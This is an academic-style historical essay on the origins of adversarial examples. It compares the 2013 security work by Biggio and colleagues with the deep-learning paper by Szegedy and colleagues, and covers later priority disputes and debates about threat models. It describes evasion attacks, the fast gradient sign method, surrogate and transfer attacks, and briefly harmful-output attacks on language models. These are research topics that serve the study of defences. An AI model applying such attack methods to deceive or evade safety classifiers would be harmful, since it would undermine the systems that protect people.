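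The second name probably echoes hard-negative mining, a computer-vision training method to which Szegedy and colleagues compared their search. The method finds the training examples that a model gets most wrong, then trains the model further with more emphasis on those. Many vision researchers also trained on randomly distorted copies of their images. Szegedy's group considered this inefficient because the random distortions resemble one another and never adapt to the model. An optimiser could instead find the distortions that the current model handled worst. The group therefore saw the altered images partly as training material, while the security group saw them mainly as attacks.

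### Can this detector be beaten, or what has this network learned?

Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to find weaknesses before attackers did, measure the damage and prepare defences. They therefore plotted the share of malicious files that each detector missed as the attacker added more keywords, up to 50. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how networks represent images, starting with whether single units carry meaning. For that purpose, they only needed to show that almost every correctly classified image has a misclassified one very close to it.

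The different aims are easiest to see in the transfer tests, where the experiments are most alike. Biggio and colleagues took their result as a warning that a skilled attacker with incomplete knowledge could still succeed. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the altered images were an accident of one training run. They concluded that the blind spots are connected to the data in a non-obvious way, because many of the images also fooled other networks.

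Biggio and Roli later gave the same explanation, writing that the parallel discovery "started from different premises". They cited a talk by Goodfellow, so members of both groups agree on this point. They added that Szegedy's group had been trying to interpret what networks learn, and had expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. Anguelov recalled a more practical aim, which was to build an object detector. In both accounts, the researchers at Google were not trying to defeat a security system.

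### What did each group expect?

Biggio and colleagues began by rejecting the usual assumption that future data will come from the same source as the training data, because spammers and malware writers change their samples in response to filters. They could therefore assume that someone would try to fool the classifier, and ask how much effort it took. They used the distance between the original sample and the altered one to represent that effort.

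Szegedy and colleagues measured distance for another reason. They expected a good network to tolerate small changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". A researcher can therefore assume that an image close to the original has the same correct label. A malware researcher doesn't need to measure distance to know the correct label, since a file that still carries a working exploit is malicious however much else in it has changed.

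The two groups were also surprised by opposite results. Szegedy and colleagues found it intriguing that networks failed. Biggio and colleagues used the word "interestingly" when they reported that networks seemed to hold up much better than support vector machines. They then asked why the attack had stalled. Researchers who had expected networks to be stable would have had less reason to look further.

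### Files that must work and pictures that must look the same

An altered PDF must still open and run its malicious code, but nobody compares it with an earlier version. A photograph has no function to preserve, so the natural standard is whether a person can see the change. If they can't, the network's mistake is obvious.

Both groups used MNIST, so their digit experiments allow a rough test of how much the data mattered. With the mimicry term, the security group's three turned into something between a three and a seven, which Biggio and colleagues presented as what mimicry should do. The same picture would have been a poor example in the deep-learning paper, because a person might also hesitate over the label. Szegedy and colleagues contrasted their altered digits with noisy ones that a person can hardly read.

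The groups judged success differently even on the same kind of image, so the data cannot fully explain why their descriptions differed. But the use of photographs does explain the emphasis on invisibility, since a paper that used only digits could hardly have called the changes imperceptible.

### What did they read?

Biggio and colleagues list 26 references and Szegedy and colleagues list 13, with no work in common. The lists come closest to overlapping in their sources for the handwritten digits. The security group cites a 1995 comparison of recognition methods, while the deep-learning group cites the MNIST database itself. Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes co-authored both.

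About two-thirds of the security group's references concern learning under attack or from corrupted data, including work by Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, Barreno, and Globerson and Roweis. Most of the others are about PDF files and malware. The deep-learning group cites work on image and speech recognition, word representations and network visualisation, but nothing on adversarial learning. Two of its 13 references had appeared the month before, so the group was following its own field closely.

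The two groups were separated more by topic than by venue, and much of the research on attacks was easy for deep-learning researchers to find. Globerson and Roweis had published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, as had Biggio, Nelson and Laskov with their poisoning attack. A 2012 study of how to evade convex-inducing classifiers had appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and Szegedy and colleagues cite a different article from that journal.

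Reference lists are limited evidence because they show only what authors chose to cite, not everything they had read. The missing citations may also be as much a result of the groups' different questions as a cause of their different descriptions. Reading Dalvi and colleagues would have given the deep-learning group a vocabulary of adversaries and costs, but it would not have explained why a network mislabels a photograph that looks unchanged, which was what puzzled them.

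### The division was not clean

In the security paper, Biggio and colleagues also explain why classifiers fail. They point out that many classifiers' scores amount to estimates of how likely a class is for a given input, not of how common such inputs are. Training penalises errors on the available data, so a region with almost no data hardly affects the total penalty and can end up with nearly any score. A small training set makes this worse. Biggio and colleagues needed this argument to improve their attack, but it is a claim about what classifiers learn.

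The security group's method also came from interpretation, through Golland's work on brain scans. The deep-learning group's first reference, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), proposed a way to find which features most influenced a classifier's answer for one input. Szegedy and colleagues cite it for the idea that a classifier's answer can be traced back to parts of an image. Both groups therefore drew on attempts to explain classifiers, and both found that a procedure for finding what would change a classifier's answer can also produce a wrong answer.

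### Is the smallest change a good test of security?

After 2013, many researchers who wanted to make deep networks secure adopted the deep-learning group's focus on barely altered images. Biggio and Roli objected in 2017 that this confused two purposes, because Szegedy's group had introduced minimal changes to study how sensitive a network is, not to assess its security.

There was some evidence that the choice mattered, as several defences that seemed to work against minimally altered images failed when Carlini and Wagner attacked them with high-confidence ones. For security assessments, Biggio and Roli recommended plotting accuracy against the largest change the attacker may make. The designer can then say that accuracy will not fall by more than a certain amount if changes stay below a certain size. A classifier that is slightly more accurate on unaltered inputs may be much worse when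 larger changes are permitted.

The best recent case for minimal changes comes from the same group. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Biggio and Roli, uses minimum-distance attacks to draw that whole curve.

Testing at a single budget can give a misleading ranking. Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on four images are 2, 2, 2 and 2, while for model B they are 1, 1, 5 and 5. With a budget of 1.5, A gets all four right and B gets two, but with a budget of 3, A gets none right and B still gets two.

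Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals are common. Researchers usually run AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for comparing defences, with one fixed limit on how much an image can change. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 limit on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the limit on the change to any single pixel value on ImageNet, a much larger collection, all ten models moved by at least two places.

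A weak attack may miss the smallest change that fools the model, so Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-distance attacks and keep the best result for each image. In l2, a combination limited to 4,000 queries (forward and backward passes through the model) did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 queries, on 12 of 13 defences.

Minimum-distance attacks can therefore produce the full curve that Biggio and Roli wanted, but the size of the change may still be the wrong thing to measure.

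### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, but found no convincing example. Yet well over fifty then-recent papers on defences assumed that the attacker was given a randomly chosen input and could change it only slightly, usually with security as the stated reason.

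They sorted attackers by what they must preserve:

- Some must make a change that nobody can distinguish from the original.
- Some may change an input visibly as long as its content survives. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because their viewers will put up with it.
- Some need only avoid suspicion, such as a banned visitor who wears a disguise past a face-recognition camera and human guards.
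- Some must deliver a payload, such as an advertisement or working malware, in whatever form they like.
- Some have no restriction, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

The favourite example in the literature on defences was a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

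They also doubted that a limit on pixel changes matches what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it is usually a large change under all the standard distance measures. An attacker can also succeed without changing any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images.

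To illustrate the problem, Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known for MNIST. Its designers had trained the model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it under those rules. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, the model got every image wrong, although a person could read them all. In another test they drew a line across the image at random, and needed a median of only six tries to cause an error. These changes were far larger than the defence was built for, so its designers' claim still stood, but the tests showed that it covers little if the attacker only has to keep the digit readable.

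Gilmer and colleagues traced the small-change rule to the deep-learning group's question. They wrote that the early research had no security motive and that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the distance limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score. Those three had hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems, but the best solutions seemed not to. Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers either to model a realistic attacker or to give another reason for studying small changes.

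They exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from the criticism, but found it implausible that malware writers would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen malicious file. The 2013 PDF test is open to a similar objection, since an attacker who can add keywords freely has no obvious reason to stop at 50. However, Biggio and colleagues raised the limit step by step to see how each classifier's performance changed, and did not present any one value as the most an attacker would accept.

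Goodfellow co-authored the critique but disagreed with part of it. In a section of his own, he argued that for security, the number of inputs that cause errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He said designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose defences accordingly. One defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so according to the figures, it was worth using only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. In a footnote, he also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help security.

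### Replies and later assessments

The next year, Goodfellow and eight others answered the critique more fully in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They conceded that distance limits do not match real threats well. But they argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who usually has more freedom. Withstanding small changes is therefore a minimum test, and a model that passes may still be insecure.

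The argument is strongest for someone who uploads images and can set every pixel, but weaker for a malware writer who can only add to a file and so cannot make some of the changes the test allows.

Carlini and colleagues also gave reasons for such tests that do not depend on an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. The tests also expose a gap between people and machines that does not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. These reasons are close to what interested the deep-learning group in 2013.

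Opinion was still close to this position in 2025. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats distance limits as a natural starting point but finds fundamental limitations in measures that treat every direction of change and every input alike. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

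Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned with language models, where researchers have mostly given up such limits. Attacks on images need a limit because simply replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not interesting. But if a language model should never give certain harmful answers, any prompt that produces one counts as a successful attack, however it is worded. Rando and colleagues argue that dropping the limits has made attacks harder to compare and defences harder to test, though they acknowledge the view that it is progress because researchers now study real attackers instead of toy ones. They want authors to state whether they are investigating a practical security risk or trying to understand how models fail, and reviewers to judge each paper by its stated aim.

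## How did the two literatures meet, and which origin story took hold?

Deep-learning researchers did not at first cite the security work, and many people came to date the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR. By October 2016 Goodfellow, one of its co-authors, was crediting Biggio's group in lectures. Biggio and Roli objected to the 2014 date in print about a year later, and other researchers were still objecting to it in 2026. The dispute is over emphasis and citation, since none of the main accounts denies that the earlier work exists.

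### An adversary without the security literature

The first major follow-up to the 2013 deep-learning paper was *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It credited Szegedy's group with "an intriguing discovery" and listed 19 references. Four of these concern inputs that fool a model or ways to resist them, and none is about spam, malware or any other security problem.

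Yet the new attack was closer to the security group's than Szegedy's had been. Szegedy's group had looked for the smallest change that altered the label. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the most harmful one, as Biggio's group had done. They called their attack the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image x, J is the loss used in training, θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and ε is the most that any one pixel may change. The attacker computes the gradient once, then brightens each pixel by ε if that raises the loss and darkens it by ε if not. On a linear classifier with weights 3 and 4 and ε = 1, the best change within the limit moves the score by 3 + 4 = 7. On a neural network, the method only approximates the best change, because the gradient shifts as the image changes.

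With ε = 0.25 on digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the method made a linear softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images and a stronger network 89.4%. Szegedy's L-BFGS search had been too slow for much retraining, but the new attack was fast enough to produce fresh examples throughout training. Training on these examples cut the network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues described such training as minimising the worst-case error "when the data is perturbed by an adversary", and likened it to learning to play a game.

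Security researchers would have recognised much of this. Dalvi and colleagues had treated spam filtering as a game in 2004, and Globerson and Roweis had trained classifiers against worst-case deletions in 2006. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst permitted change lowers the score for the correct label by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Xu and colleagues had already published a closely related result for linear SVMs in 2009, as Biggio and Roli later pointed out. They had proved that training against worst-case changes of limited size amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The deep-learning paper now described the problem in terms of an adversary, a game and a worst case, but its readers would not have learned from it that other people had been studying these ideas.

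### Security researchers take up deep networks

By 2016 security conferences were publishing papers on adversarial examples for deep networks. The security researchers Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel co-wrote many of them. One of these papers proposed a defence called distillation, which hides the gradient from the attacker. The next year, Papernot and McDaniel published an attack with Goodfellow that gets around such a defence. They computed the attack on a smoother surrogate model, which they called a substitute.

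Biggio and Roli recognised this as the idea behind their group's 2013 surrogate attack and gave it as an example of deep-learning research "independently re-discovering" ideas already known in the older field. Another of their examples was the iterative attack with projected gradients, which has the same structure as the 2013 evasion algorithm.

The two groups of researchers also used some of the same words for different things. In the taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006, a targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs, such as one spammer's message. In a 2016 paper, Papernot and co-workers used "targeted" for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label, such as making a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An attack can be targeted in either sense without the other. Biggio and Roli declined to adopt the new usage and called attacks of the second kind "error-specific".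 The newer sense seems to have prevailed, at least among deep-learning researchers. By 2018 Goodfellow was using it without comment.

The two lines of research overlapped most in malware detection. In 2017 Grosse, Papernot and others published *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*, which applied the deep-learning group's term to a subject on which Biggio's group had tested its attack. Biggio and Roli complained that adversarial examples now "seem to be a novel threat" even in malware detection, although researchers had known for years that malware detectors could be evaded. But Biggio's group had begun to use the term too, and subtitled its 2017 paper on attacking a robot's vision system *Adversarial Examples against the iCub Humanoid*.

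### How did Goodfellow tell the history?

Goodfellow became the best-placed witness on the deep-learning side because he helped write the 2013 paper and then lectured on the subject for years. In a guest lecture at Berkeley on 5 October 2016, he showed a timeline with four entries: Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 ("fool spam filter"), Biggio in 2013 ("fool neural nets"), Szegedy in 2013 ("fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly") and his own 2014 paper ("cheap, closed form attack").

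The order is fair to the security researchers, but the description of Biggio's paper is a little odd, because his group had mainly attacked support vector machines and had found neural networks harder to fool. The older work appeared only in the timeline. Goodfellow opened the lecture with a list of the nine papers it would cover, which started with Szegedy's and included neither Dalvi's nor Biggio's. A student would therefore have seen the security research credited on one slide and learned the subject from later papers.

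Goodfellow (2017) showed the same four entries that September in a research workshop talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*. This time he warned on a slide near the start that the talk "focuses on the concepts, not the history or the inventors". In a lecture at Stanford, he also put Biggio's paper first in a list of recent work.

Goodfellow gave the fullest account the following year, in the keynote *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018). He said that the deep-learning community "first started to pay attention" to such mistakes when Szegedy showed that imperceptible changes could cause them. He was dating that community's interest, not the start of the attacks. He called the work of Biggio's group "concurrent" and noted that it was published earlier in 2013.

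Goodfellow added that his first written record of Szegedy's work was a 2012 e-mail from the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The date fits Szegedy's memory of a long delay before publication better than Anguelov's memory that the discovery came in "2013 or so". The e-mail is private, and Goodfellow did not describe its contents.

The two sides do make competing claims about who first found that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Goodfellow said Szegedy's group was the first to observe this. Biggio and Roli described their own group's surrogate test as the first experiment to show it, at least for an attacker who knows what type of classifier the target is.

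### Who named it, and what does the name cover?

Goodfellow also said in the 2018 keynote that he had coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper, and so felt entitled to "push a definition". In that paper the term had meant images with small or imperceptible changes. Goodfellow now preferred to apply it to any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. He gave the example of a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision system tagged only as "material". He had looked for an unusual setting that would confuse the system, without computing any change to the picture.

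The newer definition also means that an adversarial example can in principle fool people as well as models, because a mistake is judged against what is in the picture. An attempt that fails still counts, since the attacker only has to intend a mistake. If only successful attempts counted, as Goodfellow pointed out, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples by definition.

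A spam email with a dozen added words counts as an adversarial example under the newer usage of the term, though it did not under the 2013 usage. Biggio and Roli also use the term broadly, calling the doctored emails of 2004 and 2005 "the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers". This supports their case that the subject is older than deep learning's interest in it. But it also means that people now describe the older research with a name from the newer, and anyone who looks up the name's origin will find Szegedy's paper.

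### "The primary misconception"

Biggio and Roli wrote in the introduction to their history of the field that the "primary misconception" concerns the field's start date, "which is not 2014". They cited eleven recent papers that implicitly accepted the wrong date, eight in computer security and three in computer vision.

By Biggio and Roli's count, security researchers were at least as likely to get the history wrong as deep learning researchers. The count is less broad than it looks, because Papernot and McDaniel co-authored five of the eight security papers. Biggio and Roli quoted none of the eleven papers, but their word "implicitly" suggests that they objected to where the papers began their accounts of earlier work, rather than to an explicit claim that the field began in 2014.

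They cited workshops held from 2007 and a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* as evidence of an established field. They considered Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 paper the first important work, but added that Matsumoto and others had "even earlier" fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material. Whether that counts as an attack on machine learning, and therefore when the field began, depends on how broadly one defines the field.

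Biggio and Roli were friendly in tone towards Szegedy's group. They wrote of a "parallel discovery", said that it had raised enormous interest in both vision and security, and thanked Goodfellow for comments on their timeline of evasion attacks. The timeline sets the security research beside the research on deep networks and links related findings, such as the 2013 surrogate attack and the 2017 substitute-model attack.

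Biggio and Roli's timeline makes the gap between the two discoveries look wider than it was, because they dated each paper by its appearance at a peer-reviewed conference or in a journal. That puts the evasion paper in 2013 and Szegedy's in 2014, although Szegedy's group posted its paper online only three months after the evasion paper came out. In his slides, Goodfellow used the date of posting, which puts both in 2013. Either rule is reasonable if applied throughout, and Biggio and Roli stated theirs, but a reader who sees only the years could easily conclude that one group was a year ahead.

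By October 2025 Biggio was putting the point more strongly. On one of the keynote's slides, headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!", Biggio wrote that Szegedy's group had "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples, which implies that others had already found them, not that the discoveries happened at about the same time. The next slide returns to the milder "independent discovery".

Even so, Biggio organised the keynote around 2014. Its two historical parts are "The first decade – Before A.E." and "The second decade – After A.E.", where A.E. stands for adversarial examples. The slide on Szegedy's paper is titled "2014: The Discovery of Adversarial Examples", and the next shows how the number of papers then "boomed". Biggio evidently accepts 2014 as a turning point and objects only to calling it the beginning.

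### What do recent surveys and reference works say?

The complaint was still being made in May 2026, when Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) published a twenty-year survey of the field, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They called the idea that the field began in 2014 a "widespread misconception" and cited four works that "appear to accept" the date. The first is Biggio and Roli's history, which disputes that date. The same introduction later cites the history appropriately, for its definitions of threat models.

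The mistake may have been a numbering error. The introduction to the 2026 survey closely follows Biggio and Roli's, and references 2 to 5 are the same four papers in the same order. Biggio and Roli's list of papers that accept the 2014 date also starts with reference 13, but in their history reference 13 is an article by McDaniel, Papernot and Celik.

The other three works that Tekeste and colleagues cite are from 2018 and 2019. The four citations are therefore poor evidence of what researchers believed in 2026, although the misconception may well have survived until then.

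In their own account of the history, however, Tekeste and colleagues credit Szegedy's group with the first demonstration that deep learning was vulnerable. They also write that Biggio's evasion paper turned the subject into a scientific discipline, and they place that 2013 paper among the foundations laid in the mid-2000s. Biggio claims less than this. In his keynote timeline, he credits the "first consolidated view" of the problem to Barreno, Nelson and others, for work between 2006 and 2010.

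The IEEE, the engineering association whose journal carried the 2026 survey, also has a web page introducing the subject. According to the page, Szegedy's group established "the central observation motivating the field" in 2013, which was that an imperceptible change can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. This is a fair account of what the group found, but the finding cannot have motivated the people who were studying spam filters nine years earlier, and it is a poor description of what motivated Biggio's group. The page mentions a standards document from 2025, so it is not simply out of date.

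That document is a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its aims was to settle terminology that differed between communities. NIST (2025) combined the two vocabularies by using "evasion attack" for what the attacker does and "adversarial example" for the altered input that results. It cites three works together when it defines adversarial examples and does not name a single discoverer. It is more specific about poisoning, dating the first attacks to 2006, against software that learns to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. It places the discovery of those attacks in cybersecurity.

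### Awards

Both groups have won recognition for work from this period, but for different discoveries. According to Biggio's keynote, his group's 2012 paper on poisoning SVMs received a Test of Time award in 2022 from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the group had presented it. Biggio and Roli's history won a best-paper award and a medal from the journal *Pattern Recognition*. The keynote lists the evasion paper with these two, but without an award.

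Szegedy's paper was runner-up when ICLR gave its first Test of Time award in 2024. The organisers considered papers from the conference's first two years and wrote that this one's idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks", along with research on defences. The word "helped" allows for other contributors, but the organisers named none. When they described the winning paper, on a method of training generative models, they did mention another group that had published a similar idea at about the same time.

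It would be wrong to read much into this, because the commendations are only a few sentences long and each conference honours papers from its own past programme. Biggio's group had presented the evasion paper at a European conference on machine learning, so ICLR could not have chosen it. Still, the award is likely to reach many people who will never read a history of the field, and its commendation mentions only one of the two discoveries.

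### Why did one story spread?

The pictures must have helped, because anyone can see that a school bus is not an ostrich, whereas a list of keyword counts from a PDF file means little to most people. But pictures alone were not enough, since Globerson and Roweis had also printed altered digits, as had Biggio's group. In those earlier pictures the changes were visible, and the classifiers were simple ones that few people outside the field would have expected to trust.

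The timing mattered at least as much, because until recently mistakes by image classifiers had been, in Goodfellow's words, "the rule, not the exception". AlexNet had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, and companies were starting to build products on networks like it. A flaw in those networks interested far more people than a flaw in a PDF detector. The ICLR organisers gave a similar reason for honouring Szegedy's paper, citing first the "rising popularity of deep neural networks in real applications".

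Research on adversarial images was also easy to take up. After December 2014, a researcher with a trained network and labelled images could produce adversarial examples by computing one gradient per image. Scoring the results was just as simple, because a barely altered image keeps its original label. Repeating the PDF experiment required a collection of malware and some knowledge of what could be added to a file without breaking it.

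Goodfellow called this game of small changes "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He thought it attracted so much attention because the rules were simple but defenders found it extremely hard to win.

The number of newcomers then did much to establish the origin story that begins with Szegedy's paper. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted to arXiv in the two years before they wrote. NIST put the figure for the whole field at more than 11,354 between 2021 and July 2024. The two counts cover different ranges of topics, but by either count most of the people who have worked on these attacks arrived after Szegedy's paper, and it was probably the first paper many of them read on the subject.

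Access to the papers may have made some difference too. Szegedy's group posted its paper on arXiv, where deep-learning researchers look for new work, before presenting it anywhere. Biggio's group did not post the evasion paper there until August 2017, almost four years after publication. By then there was a large literature whose writers traced its origins to Szegedy. But the evasion paper had been available in the published proceedings of a machine-learning conference, and Goodfellow had put it on a slide ten months before it reached arXiv. The security researchers whom Biggio and Roli criticised were also used to finding work in conference proceedings.

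Another cause is that authors often take their account of a field's past from an earlier paper's introduction, along with its errors. Biggio and Roli's history, for example, misdated the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop to 2013. Tekeste and colleagues gave the same wrong year eight years after that history appeared in print.

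## Which claims to have been first hold up?

The question of who discovered adversarial examples has no single answer because it combines at least ten claims. The published papers support the security group's claim to have been first to use gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. They also support the deep-learning group's claim to have been first to fool deep networks with imperceptible changes to photographs. Several other claims belong to neither group.

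| Claim | Earliest known case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evading a linear classifier | Spam researchers, 2004 | Older than both 2013 papers |
| Gradient-based evasion of a nonlinear SVM | Security group, September 2013 | Holds |
| Gradient-based evasion of a neural network | Security group, September 2013 | Holds, for small networks |
| An altered image that fools a classifier | Spammers, about 2007 | Older than both 2013 papers |
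| Changes too small to see | Deep-learning group, December 2013 | Holds for trained classifiers, though not for all image software |
| Fooling deep networks on photographs | Deep-learning group, December 2013 | Holds |
| Transfer to another model | Spam researchers, 2004, in a simple form | Each 2013 group added something different |
| Iterative attack with projection | Security group, September 2013 | Holds |
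| Retraining a network on computed attacks | Deep-learning group, December 2013 | Holds, though the security group had suggested retraining |
| The term "adversarial example" | Deep-learning group, December 2013 | Holds |

Such verdicts are provisional, since an earlier and forgotten paper can always turn up.

### Evading linear and nonlinear classifiers

Biggio and Roli correctly date the first important work to 2004, but they credit a paper by Dalvi and colleagues that came seven months after Graham-Cumming's "Bayes vs. Bayes" attack.

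The security group's claim to the first gradient-based evasion of a nonlinear SVM holds up. Biggio and colleagues drew on Golland's technique, but Golland had used it to interpret a classifier, not to evade one.

The claim about neural networks also holds up, though the networks had only 5 or 20 hidden units and the attack usually needed the mimicry term to succeed.

The September 2013 paper also has the best claim to have introduced the iterative attack with projection. Projected gradient descent was already a standard way to solve optimisation problems with constraints, and the paper's contribution was to use it for evasion. In his keynote timeline, Biggio places a similar attack on deep networks, by Kurakin and others, in 2016. The deep-learning group's L-BFGS search also took repeated steps and kept every pixel between black and white, but it set no limit on the distance from the original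 image.

### Had anyone fooled a computer with an altered image before?

Spammers were altering images to fool classifiers by about 2007. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their messages in pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded with optical character recognition (OCR), which classifies shapes as letters. Spammers then added random noise that confused the OCR software but left the message readable. The noise was easy to see, and the spammers did not compute it from the software's scores.

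Attacks on digital watermarks are closer to the 2013 work. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, often to protect copyright, and a simple detector looks for it by correlating the image with the pattern. In an oracle attack, someone with access to a detector keeps altering a marked image until the detector no longer finds the watermark, while trying to preserve the picture. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, write the attacker's problem as:

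minimise d(t) subject to f(x̃ + t) = y⁻

Here x̃ is the marked image, t is the change, d(t) measures its size, and y⁻ is the answer "no watermark". This is the deep-learning group's minimum-distance problem in different symbols. Cox and Linnartz had described attacks of this kind in the late 1990s. Quiring and colleagues concluded that researchers studying watermarks and those studying attacks against machine learning had developed similar methods without noticing.

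There are two differences. First, the designer of a watermark chooses the pattern, so a detector doesn't have to learn its boundary from examples. Second, if the attack has destroyed the watermark, the detector is arguably correct when it finds none.

Other researchers attacked software that finds copies of a picture. Much of it used SIFT, a hand-designed method that describes an image by the areas around distinctive points, called keypoints. In 2009 Hsu and others proposed adding small patches to an image to remove its keypoints, so that a pirated copy would no longer match the original. In *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (2010), Do, Kijak and colleagues tried this on 1,000 pictures from a collection of 100,000. The strongest version removed 84% of the keypoints on average, but the system still found every original, because the patches had created new keypoints close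 to the old ones. The average distortion works out at about 6 of 255 grey levels in root mean square, compared with less than 2 for the deep-learning group's photographs.

The same researchers succeeded with a more elaborate attack in *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, also from 2010. The attack removed keypoints while forging new ones, and hid pictures from a search system with a database of 100,000 images.

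The closest precedent in computer vision concerns HOG features, which record how strongly edges run in each direction within small patches of an image. Many images share the same HOG features, since brightening every pixel equally, for example, leaves the edges unchanged. *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor* (Tatu, Lauze and colleagues, 2011) altered an image so that it looked the same but had the HOG features of a different image. A classifier using only those features would have to give both images the same label. The method worked when the patches barely overlapped, but less often as the overlap increased.

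Tatu and colleagues were studying how much of an image's content hand-designed HOG features capture, but they still showed that two images can look alike to a person and very different to recognition software. Three years later, *Explaining and Harnessing* drew a similar lesson about deep networks. Researchers had been using the distance between two images' network features to measure how different the images look, and adversarial examples showed that this measure could be badly wrong.

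Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote in a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, that the results on deep networks were "not completely new to Computer Vision" and pointed readers to the HOG paper. The deep-learning group's claim to have been first to use imperceptible changes holds for classifiers trained on examples, but other researchers had already shown that changes people overlook could mislead image software.

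### Who first showed transfer?

Both sides have claimed the first evidence of transfer, and both have sometimes overstated their claims. Graham-Cumming's 2004 attack, which used one spam filter to beat another, relied on a simple form of transfer. In September 2013, the security group extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers and to attacks computed from gradients.

Biggio and Roli's claim to have been first is accurate for gradient attacks in which the surrogate is the same type of classifier as the target, and in one place they limit the claim to that case. Elsewhere in the same history, they write that the 2013 paper was the first to show transfer "between learning algorithms", and that a paper by Papernot and others later showed it for deep networks. But every surrogate tested in the 2013 paper was the same type of classifier as its target.

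The broader version also leaves out the deep-learning paper of December 2013, which tested transfer between different types of model, such as from a linear classifier to neural networks. Goodfellow's statement that Szegedy's group was the first to observe transfer is correct for this kind of test, but too broad if it includes surrogate attacks.

### Who first trained on attacks, and who chose the name?

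Spam filters had long learned from real attacks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* describes the usual cycle, in which spammers write "che4p" for "cheap" and designers retrain the filter on the new messages.

Of the two 2013 groups, only Szegedy's tried retraining on computed attacks. Biggio credits that group in his keynote with this early form of adversarial training.

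The term "adversarial examples" also came from the deep-learning group. The word "adversarial" had appeared in the titles of papers on spam since 2004, and the September paper uses "adversarial data" and "attack samples", but not "adversarial examples".

### Two mistakes in later accounts

A popular online account of the field dates the first gradient-based attacks on SVMs and neural networks to 2012–2013. The 2012 paper it cites describes a gradient-based poisoning attack on SVMs, so the date is defensible for attacks in general. But the account is about when researchers learned that nonlinear classifiers were easy to evade, and the poisoning paper did not test evasion or attack neural networks. The first gradient-based evasion attacks and the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks both date from September 2013. A reader who combines the 2012 date with the usual 2014 date for Szegedy's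 paper would see a gap of two years, when the real gap was three months.

The other mistake concerns the classifier the security group attacked when it turned an image of a three into a seven. Biggio and Roli call the group's altered digits the first adversarial examples on MNIST "against nonlinear learning algorithms". A slide in Biggio's keynote specifies a nonlinear SVM with an RBF kernel and cites the 2013 paper. But in that paper, Biggio and colleagues wrote that the classifier was an SVM with a linear kernel.

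The group's 2014 chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describes the same digit test with the same linear kernel, not a repeat with a nonlinear one. Its introduction may have helped cause the confusion, because it reports that SVMs are vulnerable "for both linear and non-linear kernels" in applications that include digits and PDF files. A reader could easily take this to mean both kernels in both applications, but the nonlinear evasion results were all on PDF files.

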